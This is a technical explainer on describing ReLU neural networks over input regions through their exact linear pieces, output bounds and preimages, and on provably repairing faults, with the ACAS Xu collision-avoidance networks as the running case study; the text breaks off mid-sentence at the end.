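# Describing what a neural network does across a region of inputs, and using the description to repair it

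## What it means to describe a network over a region of inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training by fitting the function to examples. Engineers use networks to recognise images, process language and control vehicles. They usually judge a trained network by counting its mistakes on a test set, a finite list of inputs whose correct outputs are known. This count doesn't show how the network behaves on the inputs between those on the list.

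Some methods that draw on program verification describe what a network does across a whole *input region*, a set of inputs that is usually infinite. One example is the set of all positions a nearby aircraft could occupy relative to one's own. If the description shows a fault, other methods change the network's weights to remove it, and some of these come with a proof that the fault is gone.

### Layers, ReLU units and linear pieces

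Most of this work concerns feed-forward networks, in which numbers enter at one end, pass through a fixed sequence of layers and leave at the other end, with no loops. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an *activation function* to the sum. The commonest activation function here is the *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. In matrix form, layer i turns the vector v_{i-1} into

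v_i = ReLU(W_i v_{i-1} + b_i),

where W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the biases, and the ReLU acts on each component separately. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so that outputs can be negative.

If one took the ReLUs out, the whole network would collapse into a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, because a chain of affine functions is itself affine. Every bend in the network's graph therefore comes from a ReLU switching on or off. The *activation pattern* of an input is the record of which ReLUs are on and which are off for that input. Once the pattern is fixed, the non-linearity disappears, since a unit that is on hands its sum through and a unit that is off contributes zero. For a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) the function becomes

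y = W_2 D (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. As long as D stays the same, y is one affine function of x. Deeper networks have one such matrix per layer, and the argument carries over.

The set of inputs that share a pattern is defined by linear inequalities, one for the sign of each unit's sum. Such a set has flat sides, and inside a bounded region it is a *polytope* (a segment, a polygon, or the equivalent in more dimensions). Each such set is a *linear piece* of the network, which most papers call a linear region. The pieces fit together edge to edge and cover the whole input region.

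Convolutions and max-pooling, the standard ingredients of image recognition, have the same piecewise-linear structure as ReLU layers. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur) introduces a tool of the same name for computing the pieces. It reports that nearly all the leading image models bundled with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, have this structure. Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no linear pieces, so methods that depend on such pieces do not apply to them directly.

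A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show most of what follows:

y = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1), for x ≥ 0.

This example is the non-negative half of one that *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses to explain its repair method. The paper's version has a third unit for negative inputs.

| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x - 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | on | off | -x |
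| above 1 | on | on | -x + (x - 1) = -1 |

The graph slopes down until x = 1 and is flat after that. Over the region [0.5, 1.5], the network has two pieces. On [0.5, 1] the output falls from -0.5 to -1, and on [1, 1.5] it stays at -1.

### What a handful of tests can miss

Suppose this network must follow the straight line y = -0.25 - 0.5x on [0.5, 1.5], with an error of at most 0.22. Six evenly spaced tests, at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, give errors of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so they all pass. But the error exceeds 0.22 everywhere between 0.94 and 1.06, and reaches 0.25 at x = 1. More tests would shrink the gaps between test points without eliminating them, and the number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Testing ten values per input takes 100,000 tests for a network with five inputs.

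If we know the pieces, we can settle the question by evaluating the network at their endpoints, x = 0.5, x = 1 and x = 1.5. On each piece the network and the target line are both affine, so their difference is too, and an affine function on a segment takes its largest and smallest values at the ends. The same reasoning works for polygons and higher-dimensional polytopes, with corners in place of endpoints. These endpoints and corners are called *key points*.

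### Exact pieces, output bounds and measures of correctness

The most complete description available is a list of all the pieces in a region, with the affine function that holds on each. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, computed such lists for two-dimensional regions by cutting the region up layer by layer, wherever a unit switches. They used the lists to find exactly which outputs the region can produce and which inputs in the region lead to a chosen set of outputs (the *preimage* of that set). The number of pieces limits this method, because each ReLU can in principle double the number of activation patterns, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 patterns.

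*Output bounds* are a range certain to contain every output on the region. They leave out how the output varies within the region, and are used for questions such as "can the output ever go above this value?" In the example, when x is in [0.5, 1.5], ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and ReLU(x - 1) lies between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between -1.5 and 0. The true range is -1 to -0.5. The computed range is correct but loose because it pairs the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, and no single x produces both. It is tight enough to prove that y never exceeds 0, but not that y stays above -1.2, although y does. So if the computed range satisfies a requirement, the requirement is proved for the region, but if it doesn't, the cause may be a real fault in the network or only the looseness of the calculation.

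Bounds take little compute, and loose ones can be tightened, for instance by putting straight lines above and below each ReLU instead of using fixed ranges. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best-performing *verifiers*, programs that try to prove a property or find an input that breaks it, combine linear bounds with branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into cases until the bounds on each case are tight enough. Bounds can also guide a repair. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, bound a classifier's outputs over everyone who resembles a given person except in attributes such as gender or age, and then adjust the network until all of them get the same decision.

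When a network violates a requirement, it can still be useful to measure how much of the region it gets right. The network meets the straight-line requirement on 88% of the region, since the faulty stretch has width 0.12 in a region of width 1. For larger networks, researchers estimate this share. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) treats exact preimages as computationally intractable and approximates them with a method modelled on random forests (collections of randomised decision trees). The method gives guarantees that hold with high probability on the purity of the approximate set (how free it is of inputs that do not belong) and on how much of the true preimage it covers. A percentage can be used to compare two imperfect networks, but it does not show where the faults are. A collision-avoidance system that is correct on 99.9% of the region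 is still unsafe if the remaining 0.1% contains the situations in which aircraft collide.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of possible collisions. ACAS X is a newer design, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft, which can advise a turn. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the replacement, an array of 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

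Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory, of which there are five, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, for which *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) lists nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The other five quantities are the network's inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle at which the intruder lies
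- the intruder's relative heading
- the speed of one's own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the network's advice is the option with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, with about 13,000 weights and biases in total.

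Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulations can prove that a continuous function has no faults. They wrote ten *properties*, each specifying an input region and the outputs allowed on it. Property 8 applies when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. The network must then output either "clear of conflict" or weak left again. After about 11 hours, their verifier, Reluplex, found a *counterexample*, an input in the region whose output violates the property. Simulations had already found the same fault, so it is not evidence that testing misses faults.

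Sotoudeh and colleagues plotted the advisories exactly over a two-dimensional slice of the inputs. They found an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left can trigger a weak left advisory, which turns the aircraft towards the intruder. They also found small patches of strong turns where weak ones belonged. They expect that a plot from sampled points would likely miss such behaviour. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which studies open-source networks modelled on the same prototypes, warns that a wrong advisory can steer an aircraft into a near mid-air collision.

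Ladner and colleagues still include ACAS Xu as a competition benchmark, with 186 combinations of network and property and a limit of 116 seconds for each. The original runs took anything from seconds to days. Results on ACAS Xu call for caution because its networks are tiny, while the same competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties also constrain only one advisory at a time, whereas in flight each turn changes the next input. The 2022 study of the early prototype examined that closed loop and found the compressed system unsafe.

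### The repair problem and how to score a repair

Finding a counterexample does not remove the fault. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) define *provable repair* as turning a network N into a new network N' that satisfies a stated property on every input in a given region. In one of their examples, the small network above must be repaired so that its output is between -0.8 and -0.4 for every x in [0.5, 1.5]. The original network's output leaves that range as soon as x exceeds 0.8.

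The property alone is too weak a demand. A network that outputs -0.6 for every input satisfies it perfectly and is useless for anything else. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore look for the smallest change to the weights that does the job, and they score a repair in four ways:

- *Efficacy* is the share of the inputs to be repaired that N' gets right.
- *Generalisation* is the accuracy of N' minus the accuracy of N on similar inputs that played no part in the repair.
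- *Drawdown* is the accuracy of N minus the accuracy of N' on unrelated inputs, so a lower figure is better and a negative one means an improvement.
- *Running time* is how long the repair takes.

A network that reads handwritten digits might fail on foggy images. The repair uses some foggy digits, tests on other foggy digits measure its generalisation, and tests on clean digits measure its drawdown. If accuracy on clean digits falls from 96% to 93%, the drawdown is 3 points. Software engineers call this harm a regression, and *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that earlier studies reduced it but did not report a repair that avoided it entirely.

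A provable repair has 100% efficacy over the whole region by construction, but when a method works from samples, an efficacy of 100% applies only to those samples. Generalisation and drawdown are measured on finite test sets for both kinds of method, because the proof does not cover inputs outside the region.

### Why retraining and fine-tuning give no guarantee

The obvious way to repair a faulty network is to train it more. *Retraining* repeats the training with the faulty inputs added to the original data. This takes a lot of computation, and its outcome is partly random. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on repair by patching, points out that retraining is also impossible when the data are private or belong to a third party that never shared them. *Fine-tuning* continues training from the existing weights on a smaller set of new examples. It takes less computation, but the network can lose what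 it learned from the larger set.

Both work by gradient descent, which nudges the weights to reduce the error on the training examples, so other inputs have no influence. In the straight-line case, a procedure that penalises errors above 0.22 at the six test points would correct nothing and leave the fault around x = 1 unchanged. Ma and colleagues likewise object to fairness repairs that train on pairs of similar people, because a finite sample cannot represent the whole set. They add that these methods may fail even on the sampled pairs. When Sotoudeh and Thakur fine-tuned an ACAS Xu network, it got more of the sampled points wrong than before.

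The outcome of training also depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. After a failed run, other settings might work, so an engineer can keep trying combinations without learning whether any repair exists. A fine-tuned network may still satisfy the property over the entire region, but the engineer has to run a verifier on it to find out.

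## Stating the region and the required behaviour

A verifier or a provable repair method needs the property as a formula. The usual form is

for every x in R, N(x) lies in S,

where R is the input region and S is the set of allowed outputs. Tools cope best when linear inequalities describe both sets. Many real requirements don't have that form, so engineers alter them to fit, and the proof then covers the altered version.

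### Boxes, lines, slices and other regions

The simplest region is a *box*, which gives each input component its own lower and upper limit: l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i. A box can surround a known input, letting each component vary by up to δ. It can also shrink to a single point, so *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats single inputs as a special case.

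Most ACAS Xu properties use one box, but some need two. Property 6 covers distant intruders at least 0.7 radians (40 degrees) away from straight ahead. Because angles wrap round at 180 degrees, Katz and colleagues had to write two ranges for the angle, from 0.7 to π and from -π to -0.7.

A *line* joins two inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from a clean image I to a foggy version I_f:

x = I + t(I_f - I), for t from 0 to 1.

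Here t is the amount of fog. The images have 784 pixels, but the region has only one dimension, which made it practical to repair a digit classifier along 100 such lines at once. Each line contains only blends of its own two images, so fog with a different pattern lies outside it.

A *two-dimensional slice* is a flat piece of a larger space, made up of points x = p + su + tv, where p is a starting point, u and v are directions, and the numbers s and t vary. If u and v follow two of the five ACAS Xu inputs, the other three stay fixed at their values in p.

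A general polytope can also relate inputs to each other. The condition "the intruder is at least 200 feet per second slower than one's own aircraft" is a single linear inequality, but no box can express it. Text needs different regions because words do not vary continuously.

### Inequalities or corners

There are two standard ways to store a polytope. The *H-representation* lists the inequalities that bound it, and the *V-representation* lists its corners, with every other point being a weighted average of them. A square needs four entries either way, but in higher dimensions the two lists can differ enormously in length. A box with n inputs has 2n inequalities and 2^n corners:

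| Inputs | Inequalities | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 |
| 784 | 1,568 | about 10^236 |

Other shapes have the opposite problem. If the region limits the total change summed over all inputs, it has 2n corners and 2^n inequalities.

Conversion can be hard even when the answer is short. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the general case in either direction. Because the answer may be exponentially long, theorists measure running time against the combined length of the input and output. Even by that measure, *Polynomial time vertex enumeration of convex polytopes of bounded branch-width* (2014) describes listing the corners of a bounded polytope as an open problem. If the shape may be unbounded, no algorithm runs in polynomial time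 by that measure unless P = NP.

The problem is manageable in few dimensions. According to the survey *Some Algorithmic Problems in Polytope Theory*, the best possible worst-case time for m inequalities in a fixed number of dimensions d grows as m to the power d/2, with the exponent rounded down. Ignoring constant factors, 20 inequalities take about 400 steps in five dimensions and 26 billion in sixteen. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) adds that many polytopes that arise in practice can be converted in polynomial time.

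Methods that check key points need the region's corners, so Tao and colleagues take as input the V-representation, which lists them. An engineer can supply the 32 corners of an ACAS Xu box, but a box around a whole image has too many to list.

### Output constraints

Sotoudeh and Thakur write the required behaviour as A N(x) ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A and the vector b gives one linear inequality on the outputs. For the small example network, "between -0.8 and -0.4" becomes two rows:

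y ≤ -0.4
-y ≤ 0.8

To require that class c scores highest, one compares it with every other class:

y_j - y_c ≤ 0, for every j other than c.

A digit classifier has ten classes, so this takes nine inequalities. They allow ties, but replacing the 0 with a small negative number such as -0.01 rules them out.

The ACAS Xu networks select the advisory with the lowest score, so the signs reverse and the requirement becomes y_c - y_j ≤ 0. Publications differ on this. Ma and colleagues illustrate a "clear of conflict" requirement with the formula for networks that select the highest score, and Sotoudeh and Thakur describe choosing the "higher" of two advisories. Either is fine if the software negates the scores first. If it doesn't, the highest-score formula requires "clear of conflict" to be the worst option throughout the region, and a repair tool would enforce that.

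### Why "either of two advisories" does not fit a linear program

A *linear program* is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, usually while minimizing a linear function of those numbers. Provable repair often takes this form because solvers handle it efficiently. The solutions of a linear program form a convex set, so a point halfway between two solutions is also a solution.

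ACAS Xu property 8 accepts either "clear of conflict" or weak left, and this breaks the halfway rule:

| Scores | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Clear of conflict |
| Second | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Weak left |
| Halfway | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Weak right |

The first two rows satisfy the property but the halfway row violates it, so no list of linear inequalities can describe the allowed scores.

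A verifier can get round this easily. The property fails exactly when weak right, strong left or strong right scores below both permitted advisories, so three separate searches settle the matter. Repair is harder, because the tool has to decide which advisory to aim for. It can add a variable z that must be 0 or 1, together with a very large constant M:

y_COC - y_j ≤ M(1 - z), for every j
y_WL - y_j ≤ Mz, for every j

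If z = 1, only the first line applies, and "clear of conflict" (COC) must have the lowest score. If z = 0, only the second line applies, and weak left (WL) must have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues used on/off variables the same way to encode ReLUs for a general-purpose solver. The result is a *mixed-integer program*, and with k on/off variables the solver may have to check up to 2^k combinations.

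### The 2021 rewriting of property 8

Katz and colleagues define property 8 for the network that applies when the previous advisory was weak left and 100 seconds remain until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its region is a five-dimensional box:

- distance from 0 to 60,760 feet
- angle to the intruder from -π to -0.75π, meaning behind and to the right
- relative heading from -0.1 to 0.1 radians, so the aircraft fly almost parallel
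- both speeds from 600 to 1,200 feet per second

Sotoudeh and Thakur could not use this property directly because methods for computing linear pieces worked only up to two dimensions on networks of this size, and the either-or condition did not fit their linear program. They therefore replaced the box with ten randomly chosen planar slices that contained violations. At each key point, they required whichever of the two permitted advisories the faulty network already ranked higher.

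The ten slices leave out nearly all of the region. Each is a plane, which has no volume in five dimensions, so an input picked at random from the box will almost certainly lie on none of them. After the repair, 290 of 5,466 known counterexamples on other slices still violated property 8.

Fixing the advisory in advance makes the requirement stricter than it needs to be. This keeps the repaired network close to the old one, but it excludes any repair that swaps one permitted advisory for the other. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that only changes to the last layer could satisfy this stricter version. Changes to another layer might still satisfy property 8 itself, with a different choice of advisories.

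The paper also states that any network satisfying the stricter version satisfies property 8. This is clearly true at the key points. Between them, the argument from corners to interior works only if the same inequalities apply at every corner of a linear piece. If one corner must advise "clear of conflict" and the next weak left, inputs between them can produce weak right, as in the halfway row of the table. A guarantee for the whole slice therefore needs a single target advisory on each piece, which one can arrange by cutting pieces where the preference switches.

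### Where properties come from

| Source | Typical region | Required output | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering rule | Box in physical units | A permitted action | Knowledge of the system |
| Observed failure | The failed input, or a line through it | The correct answer | The correct answer |
| Robustness | Small box around a known input | The same class | The size of the box |
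| Fairness | People who differ only in sensitive attributes | The same decision | The attributes and any tolerances |

Rules written by engineers come closest to describing what the system is meant to do. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, credit the ACAS Xu properties to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. But even experts can write a bad rule. Property 2 states that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are built to favour repeating their previous advisory. Repairing those 35 networks to satisfy the property would have removed behaviour the designers wanted.

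Observed failures are real, but they show only what has already gone wrong. If a hidden trigger makes a classifier misclassify one stop sign, requiring it to label that image "stop sign" does not cover other signs with the same trigger.

Robustness properties require the least knowledge of the application, which may be why research has concentrated on them, as *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes. It is hard to choose δ, the size of the box around an input. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs on an ACAS Xu network and found that the largest safe δ varied between them, so they expect engineers to set δ separately for each input. Unless a robustness property names the correct class, a network can also satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer throughout the box.

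Fairness has a similar limit, because a network can satisfy it by giving everyone in a group the same wrong decision. It is also an either-or condition (all approved or all refused), which is one reason Ma and colleagues use a mixed-integer program for fairness repair. Their definition can also require the same decision for people who differ slightly in ordinary attributes, such as by a few years of age. This is reasonable around selected people, but it can't hold for everyone at once unless the network ignores age. If 30-year-olds must get the same decision as 33-year-olds, and 33-year-olds the same as 36-year-olds, and so on, then people of every age must get the same decision.

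### Proofs that miss the danger

Some failures come from translating a sound requirement into a file. The standard language is VNN-LIB, and its files describe a counterexample rather than the property, so users have to negate the property by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. For the small example network, the correct search is for an x in [0.5, 1.5] with

y < -0.8 or y > -0.4.

If someone types "and" instead of "or" between the two conditions, no number satisfies both, so the verifier finds no counterexample. It then reports the property as proved, although the network violates it.

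*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with version 1.0 of the language. Version 1.0 has no formal syntax, so different verifiers accept incompatible variants. It also has no way to state the type of number, so a verifier may reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network rounds its arithmetic. Version 2.0 defines both a formal syntax and number types. Units can also cause errors, because networks usually take rescaled inputs. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, avoids hand conversion by stating its properties in clinical units and letting the specification language apply the rescaling.

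A correctly written property can still cover the wrong inputs. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) checked whether a digit classifier is always confident when it answers 0 or 9. Searching the whole pixel space produced counterexamples that were meaningless noise. Restricting the search to small boxes around real images avoids most of these, but it can also exclude realistic images that the network misreads. A box that lets each pixel change by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, consists almost entirely of the same digit with faint speckle. Fog that brightens pixels by 0.5 lies outside the box, so a network can be provably robust within it and still misread foggy digits.

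Enlarging the box does not help. If every pixel may change by 0.5, the box around any image includes a grey picture with all pixels at 0.5. The boxes around a 3 and an 8 therefore both contain that picture, and no network can classify it as both digits.

Abu Zaid and colleagues instead learn which images are typical. They train a *flow model*, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into realistic images. The most typical images correspond to a region of those random numbers that linear inequalities can describe, and the verifier searches only that region. The counterexamples it found were within the distribution of real digits. However, the proof depends on the flow model. If the model's training data had no foggy images, such images may not count as typical.

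A property of a single output can also fail to rule out dangers that develop over time. ACAS Xu property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks they tested, but any turn satisfies it, including one into the intruder's path. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder flying straight. They usually found a route to a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system turned the aircraft back when it was already moving clear of the intruder's path.

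*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that a safety guarantee must account for how the aircraft move. One way is to derive the property the network must satisfy from the aircraft's motion. For vertical collision avoidance, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a set of actions already proved safe in each situation and checks that the network always chooses one of them. This property of individual outputs then implies safety over the whole flight, as long as the model of the aircraft's motion is accurate.

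## Computing the exact linear pieces

One can find every linear piece inside a region by following the region's corners through the network layer by layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) describe how to do this for a line in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. They extended the method to flat polygons the same year in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, and the SyReNN tool handles both.

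### Cutting a line

Take the line from an input Q to an input R. The sum in each unit of the first hidden layer changes at a constant rate along the line, so its values at the two ends determine it everywhere in between. If the sum is s_Q at Q and s_R at R, then at a fraction α of the way from Q to R it is

s_Q + α(s_R - s_Q),

which is zero at

α = -s_Q / (s_R - s_Q).

If this α lies between 0 and 1, the unit switches on or off at that point, and the method cuts the line there. Otherwise the unit stays on or off along the whole line. After checking every unit, the method sorts the cuts, applies the ReLUs and goes on to the next layer.

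For the small example network on [0.5, 1.5], the sums are:

| Input | First unit: x | Second unit: x - 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first unit is positive at both ends, so it causes no cut. The second unit changes sign at α = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, halfway along the line, which gives a cut at x = 1. The method then evaluates the network at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and gets outputs of -0.5, -1 and -1. The output layer has no ReLU, so there are no more cuts, and the pieces are [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5]. The endpoint values determine the function on each piece because it is linear there. For example, at x = 0.75, halfway along the first piece, the output is -0.75, halfway between -0.5 and -1.

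In a deeper network, the method repeats these steps on each segment separately. The earlier layers together are affine on a segment, so the segment is still straight when it reaches the next layer, and a point 60% of the way along it there is also 60% of the way along the original segment in the input region. Suppose the example's output y feeds into one more unit, ReLU(y + 0.8). On [0.5, 1], the new unit's sum falls from 0.3 to -0.2, so it reaches zero after 60% of the segment, at x = 0.8. On [1, 1.5], it stays at -0.2. The longer network therefore has three pieces: [0.5, 0.8], [0.8, 1] and [1, 1.5]. Its output is 0 on the last two, but the method keeps them separate because an earlier unit switches at x = 1.

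Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a toy loan network that takes a person's age and income and returns an approval score and a premium. They consider a line of inputs along which income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. The method cuts this line at ages of about 23.3 and 26.7. The approval score is zero until the first cut, and the premium is zero after the second.

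Convolutions and other affine layers move the points without adding cuts. For max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each group, the method cuts the line wherever a different number becomes the largest. The computation often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, because most units never switch along a given line.

### Cutting a polygon

In two dimensions, the method stores a polygon as a list of its corners in counter-clockwise order. It computes a unit's sum at every corner. If no two corners have sums of opposite sign, the polygon needs no cut for this unit. Otherwise, the method uses the same formula as for a line to find the two points on the polygon's edges where the sum is zero, and splits the polygon along the line joining them.

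Take a triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and a unit whose sum is x_1 - 1. At the corners the sum is -1, 2 and -1. It reaches zero at (1, 0) on the bottom edge and at (1, 2) on the sloping edge. The line between these two points divides the triangle into a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 2), where the unit is on, and a four-sided polygon, where it is off. The method then checks the layer's other units on each part before moving on to the next layer.

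*Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) describes an earlier method that goes through the possible sign patterns of a layer. A layer of 50 units has about 10^15 of them. The polygon method processes only the patterns that occur in the region, although their number can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

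Storing a polygon's corners is also much faster than storing inequalities. Sotoudeh and colleagues used an off-the-shelf program to pass a single polygon, described by inequalities, through the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, and it took more than 0.1 seconds. At that rate, the roughly 30,000 pieces in a typical slice would take almost an hour. SyReNN finds all of them in about 0.1 seconds. Rounding errors also matter less with corners, because an error shifts a corner only slightly, while the effect of an error in an inequality's slope grows with distance. SyReNN uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its pieces are exact only up to rounding. Anyone who needs a strict proof can repeat or check the computation with exact fractions.

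The tool also has a version for graphics processors (GPUs), which takes one unit at a time and cuts all the polygons that cross its boundary together. Sotoudeh and colleagues timed both versions on one plane through the input space of several image classifiers:

| Network | Units | Pieces | CPU time | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers | 210 | 7,852 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
| Digits, 9 layers | 1,610 | 460,236 | 5.4 s | 1.8 s |
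| Digits, 6 layers | 3,000 | 665,990 | 78.3 s | 3.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 3,604 | 430,502 | 9.1 s | 4.0 s |
| Photographs, 9 layers | 1,810 | 1,523,301 | 25.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Photographs, 6 layers | 3,000 | 295,888 | 19.6 s | 1.9 s |

The number of units is a poor guide to the number of pieces. The nine-layer photograph network has fewer units than the six-layer one, but five times as many pieces on this plane.

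### Preimages and reachable outputs

With the list of pieces, a question about the network becomes a series of questions about affine functions. This makes it possible to find the exact preimage of an output set Y in a region X:

{x in X : N(x) is in Y},

which program verification calls the *weakest precondition*. To compute it, one solves the inequalities for Y on each piece and joins the results. In the small example, let Y be the outputs from -0.8 to -0.4. On [0.5, 1] the output is -x, so x must lie between 0.4 and 0.8, and the part of this range inside the piece is [0.5, 0.8]. On [1, 1.5] the output is always -1, so no input qualifies. The preimage is [0.5, 0.8], and every other input in the region breaks the requirement.

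The opposite problem is to find every output the region can produce. This set, {N(x) : x in X}, is called the *strongest postcondition*. An affine function maps a polytope to another polytope, so it is enough to compute the outputs at each piece's corners and take their convex hull. In the example, the first piece produces every output from -1 to -0.5 and the second produces only -1. Together they give exactly [-1, -0.5], whereas simple interval arithmetic gave [-1.5, 0].

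If the output set is a polytope, the preimage is a finite collection of polytopes, but together they may not be convex. The same is true of the reachable outputs. When either set is not convex, a method that returns a single convex shape has to leave out some correct points or include some wrong ones.

A classifier's decision boundaries are the borders between the preimages of its classes. Within one linear piece, the difference between two class scores is affine, so the scores tie along a straight line. The boundary can bend only where it crosses from one piece into another. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the preimage of each ACAS Xu advisory and colour each one differently to produce an exact map of the network's advice.

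### The ACAS Xu plots

Sampling can miss narrow ranges of inputs where a network's output changes. Using the line method, Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance to an intruder approaching head-on and found a short stretch of "strong left" advice surrounded by "weak left". The plot they made from sampled points for comparison didn't show it. An engineer who doesn't know the width of such a stretch can't tell in advance how densely to sample.

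For two-dimensional maps, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the exact pieces with DeepPoly, a method that bounds each output above and below by an affine function of the input. If both bounds at an input point lie in the set of outputs for one advisory, DeepPoly proves that the network gives that advisory there. Otherwise the point remains undecided. They tested eight scenarios, each with a fixed relative heading and speeds, and varied the intruder's position. The exact maps had between 30,769 and 38,965 pieces.

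DeepPoly could not classify any of the area of interest in one go, so they divided the area into a grid and ran DeepPoly on each cell. Sotoudeh and colleagues later repeated the test with a faster version of SyReNN on another machine:

| Method | 2019 times | Later times |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pieces | 10.2 to 13.0 s | 0.09 to 0.12 s |
| DeepPoly, 625 cells | 8.2 to 9.8 s | 24.9 to 27.8 s |
| DeepPoly, 3,025 cells | 39.0 to 46.7 s | 118 to 132 s |
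| DeepPoly, 10,000 cells | 128 to 153 s | 390 to 437 s |

With 625 cells, most of the interesting area was undecided, and with 10,000 the boundaries were recognisable but imprecise. The exact method is clearly the better choice for this task, though the size of its advantage is harder to determine because DeepPoly's times roughly tripled between the two tests. Sotoudeh and Thakur also point out that DeepPoly was designed to answer yes-or-no questions about small regions with many dimensions, not to map large flat ones.

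### Checking a controller over many steps

Sotoudeh and Thakur also used exact pieces to check closed-loop behaviour, in networks that control simple simulated machines. One of them keeps a pendulum upright. Its inputs are the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and its output is the acceleration the motor should apply. The state x of the pendulum changes from one step to the next by

T(x) = E(x, N(x)),

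where N is the network and E is an affine model of the pendulum's motion. The combined function T is then piecewise linear as well.

The check starts from all states in which both numbers lie between -0.35 and 0.35, and both must stay between -0.5 and 0.5. The method computes every state the pendulum can reach in one step and checks whether any are outside the safe limits. If none are, it uses the reachable states as the input region for the next step. This is *bounded model checking*, which proves safety for a fixed number of steps. If all the states reachable at some step lie inside the starting set, the proof covers every later step too.

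Sotoudeh and Thakur compared this approach with Reluplex, the verifier Katz and colleagues had used on ACAS Xu. Both had one hour per controller:

| Controller | Steps checked with exact pieces | Steps checked with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (counterexample found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

Reluplex fell behind mainly because each additional step required a new query that repeated the work for the earlier steps. The pendulum counterexample took about half an hour to find, and a check limited to 50 steps would have missed it. However, the counterexample applies to a modified controller, in which Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the original's smooth tanh function with a piecewise-linear version, min(max(x, -1), 1). All three machines also have only two state variables, which suits the polygon method. Since Reluplex dates from 2017, the results don't show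 how the method compares with current verifiers.

### Exact integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients* is a way to estimate how much each input, such as a pixel, contributed to a network's output. It compares the input x with a neutral baseline x', often a black image, and adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along the line between them. For input number i and one output F,

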